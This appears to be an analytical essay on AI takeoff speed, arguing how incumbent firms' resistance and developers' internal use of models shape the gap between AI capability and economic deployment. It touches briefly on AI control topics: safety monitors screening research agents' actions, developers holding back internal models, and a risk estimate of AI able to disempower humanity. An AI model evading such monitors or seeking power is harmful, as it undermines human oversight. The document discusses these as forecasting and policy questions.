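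*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) attributes AI's rapid adoption partly to its ability to run on existing digital infrastructure. It says the internet took around five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two. Anthropic sells AI models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and early use of a chatbot is an easy standard for adoption. The report also acknowledges that businesses may need to do costly work on their data before AI can handle complex tasks. An incumbent that already holds the data may have an advantage on those tasks over a start-up that rents the same model.

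Recent growth may also be a poor guide to later resistance. Most business users still use AI only to help with existing tasks, which rarely threatens what they sell. If Fooken and colleagues are right, some people who now support adoption will oppose it once AI can replace the work they bill for. A forecast that extends the current trend would then leave out the delay their opposition would cause.

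If a start-up can sell a product directly to its users, the forecast adjustment for delay by incumbents should be close to zero. It could be negative if the historical average already includes technologies that incumbents obstructed. A start-up that rents a model still needs permission to connect to a platform or bill an insurer, so products that depend on either could face a longer delay.

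## What the delay means for models of takeoff speed

Takeoff speed commonly refers to how fast either AI's capabilities or its economic effects go from modest to transformative. Incumbents mainly slow the economic effects, because an AI developer can use a new model in its own research before selling it to anyone. Research can speed up while insurers, platforms and customers are still deciding whether to accept the product. Slow sales could also leave developers with less money for computing power, but this effect is probably modest while investors will cover the difference.

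### How the main models treat deployment

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to "readily" automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to readily automate all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020. AI can readily automate a task if organizations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and working methods, and could make them within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task.

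Organizations don't have to make the changes for a task to count in Davidson's measure. It still counts if a hospital could install X-ray software within a year but refuses. The word "profit" leaves some ambiguity, because a law firm that bills by the hour might lose money by automating a task. But a start-up could still profit from automating it, so the ambiguity matters mainly where new firms cannot enter the market.

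Davidson measured the gap between 20 percent automation and full automation in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much as 20 percent automation. In a simple calculation, human investment alone closed that gap in about eight years, which he described as roughly how fast takeoff would be if developers used their AI only for demonstrations. In a fuller simulation, takeoff took about 12 years without help from AI and five when AI automated some of the work. When he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the median fell to about three years.

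In Davidson's model, a complete refusal to use AI would add about seven years to takeoff. AI would otherwise save that time by automating software research at AI developers, hardware research at chip companies, and work in the rest of the economy. Most incumbents control only some of the work in that last group, so they could cause only part of the delay. The model has no lag between developing AI and deploying it, which Davidson acknowledges is a limitation.

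Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead defined takeoff speed by economic output. In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. Delayed deployment can change how a takeoff is classified, because AI raises output only when people use it. If companies held back their AI for years and then released it all at once, output might double in one year without first doubling over four. The takeoff would then count as fast even if the technology had improved gradually.

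Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2021 exchange with Christiano that regulation and other barriers could keep economic output close to its usual path until very late in AI development. Better software does not by itself change building codes or medical licensing, for example. If Yudkowsky is right, ordinary economic growth is poor evidence that powerful AI is far away.

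GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, connects computing power, automation and economic growth. It includes adjustment costs, which make a sudden rise in investment more expensive than a gradual one. Suppose one data center costs $1 billion, but ten built in the same year cost $15 billion because chips and electricians are scarce. Investors would then spread construction over several years, which would slow takeoff. These costs would hold back a newcomer as much as an incumbent, so they don't represent a firm's wish to protect its existing product.

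The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the *AI 2027* scenario, models progress inside the leading AI company. One milestone is a superhuman AI researcher. A company has roughly reached it when it would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the leading company will probably reach this milestone in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and neither requires anyone outside the company to adopt the AI.

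Delayed sales could still mislead forecasters who use this kind of model. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added revenue as one of three ways to estimate when AI will automate coding. If customers adopt AI slowly, revenue will understate what the developers' models can do, and the revenue-based estimate will tend to be too late.

### When the lag changes

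Suppose AI could readily automate 20 percent of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033. The table shows when firms would automate those shares, depending on how far deployment lags.

| Lag | 20% automated | 100% automated | Length of deployed takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2030 | 2033 | 3 years |
| Constant at 3 years | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Shrinks from 3 years to 1 | 2033 | 2034 | 1 year |
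| Grows from 1 year to 3 | 2031 | 2036 | 5 years |

A constant lag moves both dates and leaves the speed unchanged. In general,

deployed takeoff = feasible takeoff + final lag − initial lag.

If the lag shrank from five years to one, the formula would give minus one year. Firms would deploy AI that automates everything in 2034, a year before they were due to deploy the version that automates 20 percent. In practice they would skip the earlier version, and the economy would go from little automation to full automation almost at once.

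Forecasters need to know whether incumbents' resistance will grow or shrink as AI improves. It could grow if AI first takes over work that nobody objects to losing and later reaches work that licensed professionals bill for, much as in Fooken and colleagues' model of doctors. It could shrink if competition forces reluctant firms to deploy AI, or if better AI is easier to install.

In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years, but that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20 percent to more than 95 percent. By the formula, the lag would grow by about seven years. He gave three reasons for the slower deployment: the usual slow spread of new technologies, caution about handing decisions to AI, and attempts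 by workers and organizations to block AI that would replace them. Only the last includes incumbents protecting their business. Judging by the earlier cases, such protection would add several years only where a gatekeeper can shut out every rival.

Davidson was not confident in the ten-year guess, and he described one way the lag could become much shorter. Developers might put off selling their AI while they used it to build better AI. Once further improvement became difficult, they would have a strong incentive to sell, and their product would be far more capable than anything the public had seen.

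### AI research inside the developers

An AI developer doesn't need permission from a customer, insurer or platform to use its own model for research. This use also doesn't threaten an existing product, because a model that writes code in place of an engineer doesn't reduce the developer's sales. Davidson's post therefore predicts that AI's effect on AI research will follow AI's capabilities fairly closely.

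Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this kind of internal deployment. In September 2026 it estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from 1 percent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. AI collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) explains that AI "leads" when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research.

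A rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months is far faster than ordinary businesses have adopted AI, and most of them use it only to help with existing tasks. The comparison is loose, because a company that builds AI has unusually skilled staff and early access. But those advantages are reasons to expect AI research to avoid most of the delay that incumbents cause elsewhere.

AI that leads a quarter of the work does not necessarily make research a quarter faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Lifland and colleagues report that METR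 would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and that it guessed AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

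Doubling labor alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both labor and computing power makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and that this added power accounts for part of the speed-up. The more the speed-up depends on buying computing power, the more a developer needs money from customers or investors.

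Internal use has its own bottlenecks. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code (Anthropic, *When AI builds itself*), and human review had become the main constraint (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Safety checks on the AI's actions have slowed the work little so far. Anthropic screens every action its research agents take, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000.

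A company's existing business can also indirectly slow its internal use of new capabilities. A DeepMind employee quoted by Axios said Google neglected agentic coding while it defended search. If that is right, Google's researchers would also have had weaker coding agents to work with.

### From slower sales to less computing power

Slower sales could reduce a developer's revenue, leaving it less to spend on chips for experiments and training. Slides titled *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe the opposite case, in which better AI automates more tasks, and the greater economic impact attracts more investment, which leads to better AI.

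When revenue is growing quickly, even a short delay in sales lowers it substantially. Willison (2026) quotes Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's annualized revenue (a month's revenue projected over a year) at $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion in July. If resistance from incumbents had delayed all of Anthropic's sales by two months, its July revenue would have been 28 percent lower.

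If a developer in that position cut its research compute by 28 percent but kept the same amount of labor, its software progress would be 14 percent slower by Greenblatt's formula. A three-year takeoff that depended entirely on software would then take about three and a half years. But AI systems that do research also run on chips, so the cut could reduce labor too. If labor also fell by 28 percent, the takeoff would take just over four years.

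These numbers are probably too high. Incumbents can delay only some sales, and few companies could sustain growth of 38 percent in two months. A developer can also raise money from investors, as Anthropic was preparing to do in November with what could have been the largest initial public offering in history. Davidson noted that impressive demonstrations can attract investment before the products earn much. But investors care about expected sales, so a delay that looked permanent would eventually reduce what they were willing to pay.

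Slower sales might speed up research for a while, because researchers can run experiments on chips that the developer has already bought and customers don't need. The shortage of chips comes later, when the developer has less money to buy more.

Revenue can also fall short of projections for reasons unrelated to incumbents. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October TechCrunch article reporting that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Price competition or overly optimistic projections could explain such a shortfall as easily as delays caused by customers' old business models.

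### Whether AI developers could hold back their own models

The leading developers now earn enough from existing models to have revenue worth protecting, but so far a new model seems to bring in more revenue than it replaces. According to figures Willison quotes, OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 35 percent in part of one quarter, helped by the launch of GPT 5.6. In the waiting model, this corresponds to the new product's profit (N) exceeding the old product's (F), in which case a firm gains nothing by waiting.

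That could change if a new AI model did the same work far more cheaply. If it sold for a fifth of the price, customers would have to buy five times as much to keep revenue the same. Even then, competition would make waiting risky. With the starting numbers from the waiting model, a firm gains 30 by delaying a year but expects to lose 250 if there is a 50 percent chance that a rival will launch first.

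A developer has a better reason to hold back a model if using it internally would put the developer ahead in research. The chips that would serve customers can run experiments instead, and rivals cannot study a model they can't access. The lost sales might be small. According to the headline of the Financial Times article that Willison quotes, Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. A company in that position could reserve its best model for its own researchers and keep most of its revenue. Withholding the model to gain a lead, rather than to avoid cannibalization, would speed up research while slowing deployment.

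Safety is another possible reason to wait. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Unlike a delayed launch, such limits would slow the growth of capabilities themselves. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing comparable data from Anthropic and offering to collaborate on shared measures.

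Common limits would also reduce h, the chance that a rival launches first, which makes it more profitable for every participant to keep selling its old model. That is not evidence that the proposal's motive is commercial, but if several developers later delayed their models at once, an outsider could not tell from the timing whether they were protecting the public or their profits. The same problem arose with Google's chatbots.

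### The argument over diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the speed at which AI spreads through the economy will limit its effects for decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful applications with them, adoption by individual users, and diffusion, in which organizations change how they work. Faster invention does not make the later stages equally fast. Organizations have to retrain people, redesign jobs and decide who is responsible for mistakes, just as factory owners had to rearrange their buildings before they got the full benefit of electricity. Where mistakes are dangerous, organizations also have to establish that the AI is reliable.

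Their argument concerns capability as well as adoption. They say some skills depend on experience that a developer cannot get in a laboratory. A self-driving car, for example, has to meet unusual situations on real roads, and its maker can expand testing only as fast as safety allows. If most valuable work is like that, slow deployment will also slow the improvement of AI. Davidson's model would then predict too fast a takeoff, because it has no such limit.

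People who expect rapid diffusion reply that AI, unlike electric motors, can do much of its own installation. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, and it runs on computers the company already owns. Companies that find it hard to change may lose customers to start-ups built around AI. Davidson's post adds that automating part of a job is often harder than it looks, because the tasks are entangled and firms usually take decades to reorganize them. An AI that can do the whole job would need less reorganization, so companies might use little AI at first and then a great deal. He also suggests that very capable AI could persuade regulators, in good faith, to allow wider use.

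The two sides expect different things over the next few years.

| What to watch | If diffusion limits the pace | If AI speeds its own adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Lag between capability and wide use | Stays at years, or grows as AI reaches riskier work | Shrinks with each generation of models |
| Start-ups built around AI | Still wait for licenses, insurers and trust | Win large market shares within a few years |
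| Skills that need real-world practice | Improve much more slowly than coding | Catch up soon after coding |
| Output and employment | Change over decades | Change within a few years of the capability |

Anthropic's research speed-up does not settle the dispute, because it concerns well-specified tasks at a software company, where failed experiments do little harm and results come back quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that such work will accelerate and still deny that hospitals or courts will change as fast. But if AI research needs little outside experience, their argument supports a slow takeoff in the economy more than a slow takeoff in capability. The dispute over capability then depends on how much better AI can become at medicine or management through research alone.

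Surveys of AI researchers suggest that many expect a long gap between capability and full automation. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, 69 years later. In the previous survey the gap was 104 years. The exact numbers deserve little weight, since rewording a question can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, and 69 years is far longer than any delay in the cases here.

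### Warning signs that arrive late

If the AI inside developers improves faster than the AI available outside, the most familiar measures of progress will lag behind the internal systems. Economic output, employment and surveys of business use reflect only what people have deployed. Revenue reflects what developers have chosen to sell, and public benchmarks mostly test released models.

If research speeds up, the gap in capability between a developer's internal and public models will grow even if the release delay stays the same. Suppose a developer uses each model internally for six months before releasing it. If its research becomes twice as fast, the public will still be six months behind, but those six months will contain as much progress as a year did before.

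Davidson's post gave about a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it became capable of disempowering humanity. He estimated that $3 trillion a year corresponds to automating about 6 percent of cognitive tasks. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of about $105 billion, or 3.5 percent of $3 trillion, although AI may add more to the economy than its sellers earn. A government that waited for a large economic effect before acting would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

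Developers' internal data would give more timely signs. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains is how much AI is speeding up AI research. They warn that outsiders could estimate this far less reliably than developers could, but that a developer may not want to be the only one publishing such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reports on how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their computing power. Anthropic says the last of these is among the easiest to verify.

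Even when outside evaluators have access, the public may not see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping other developers move faster.
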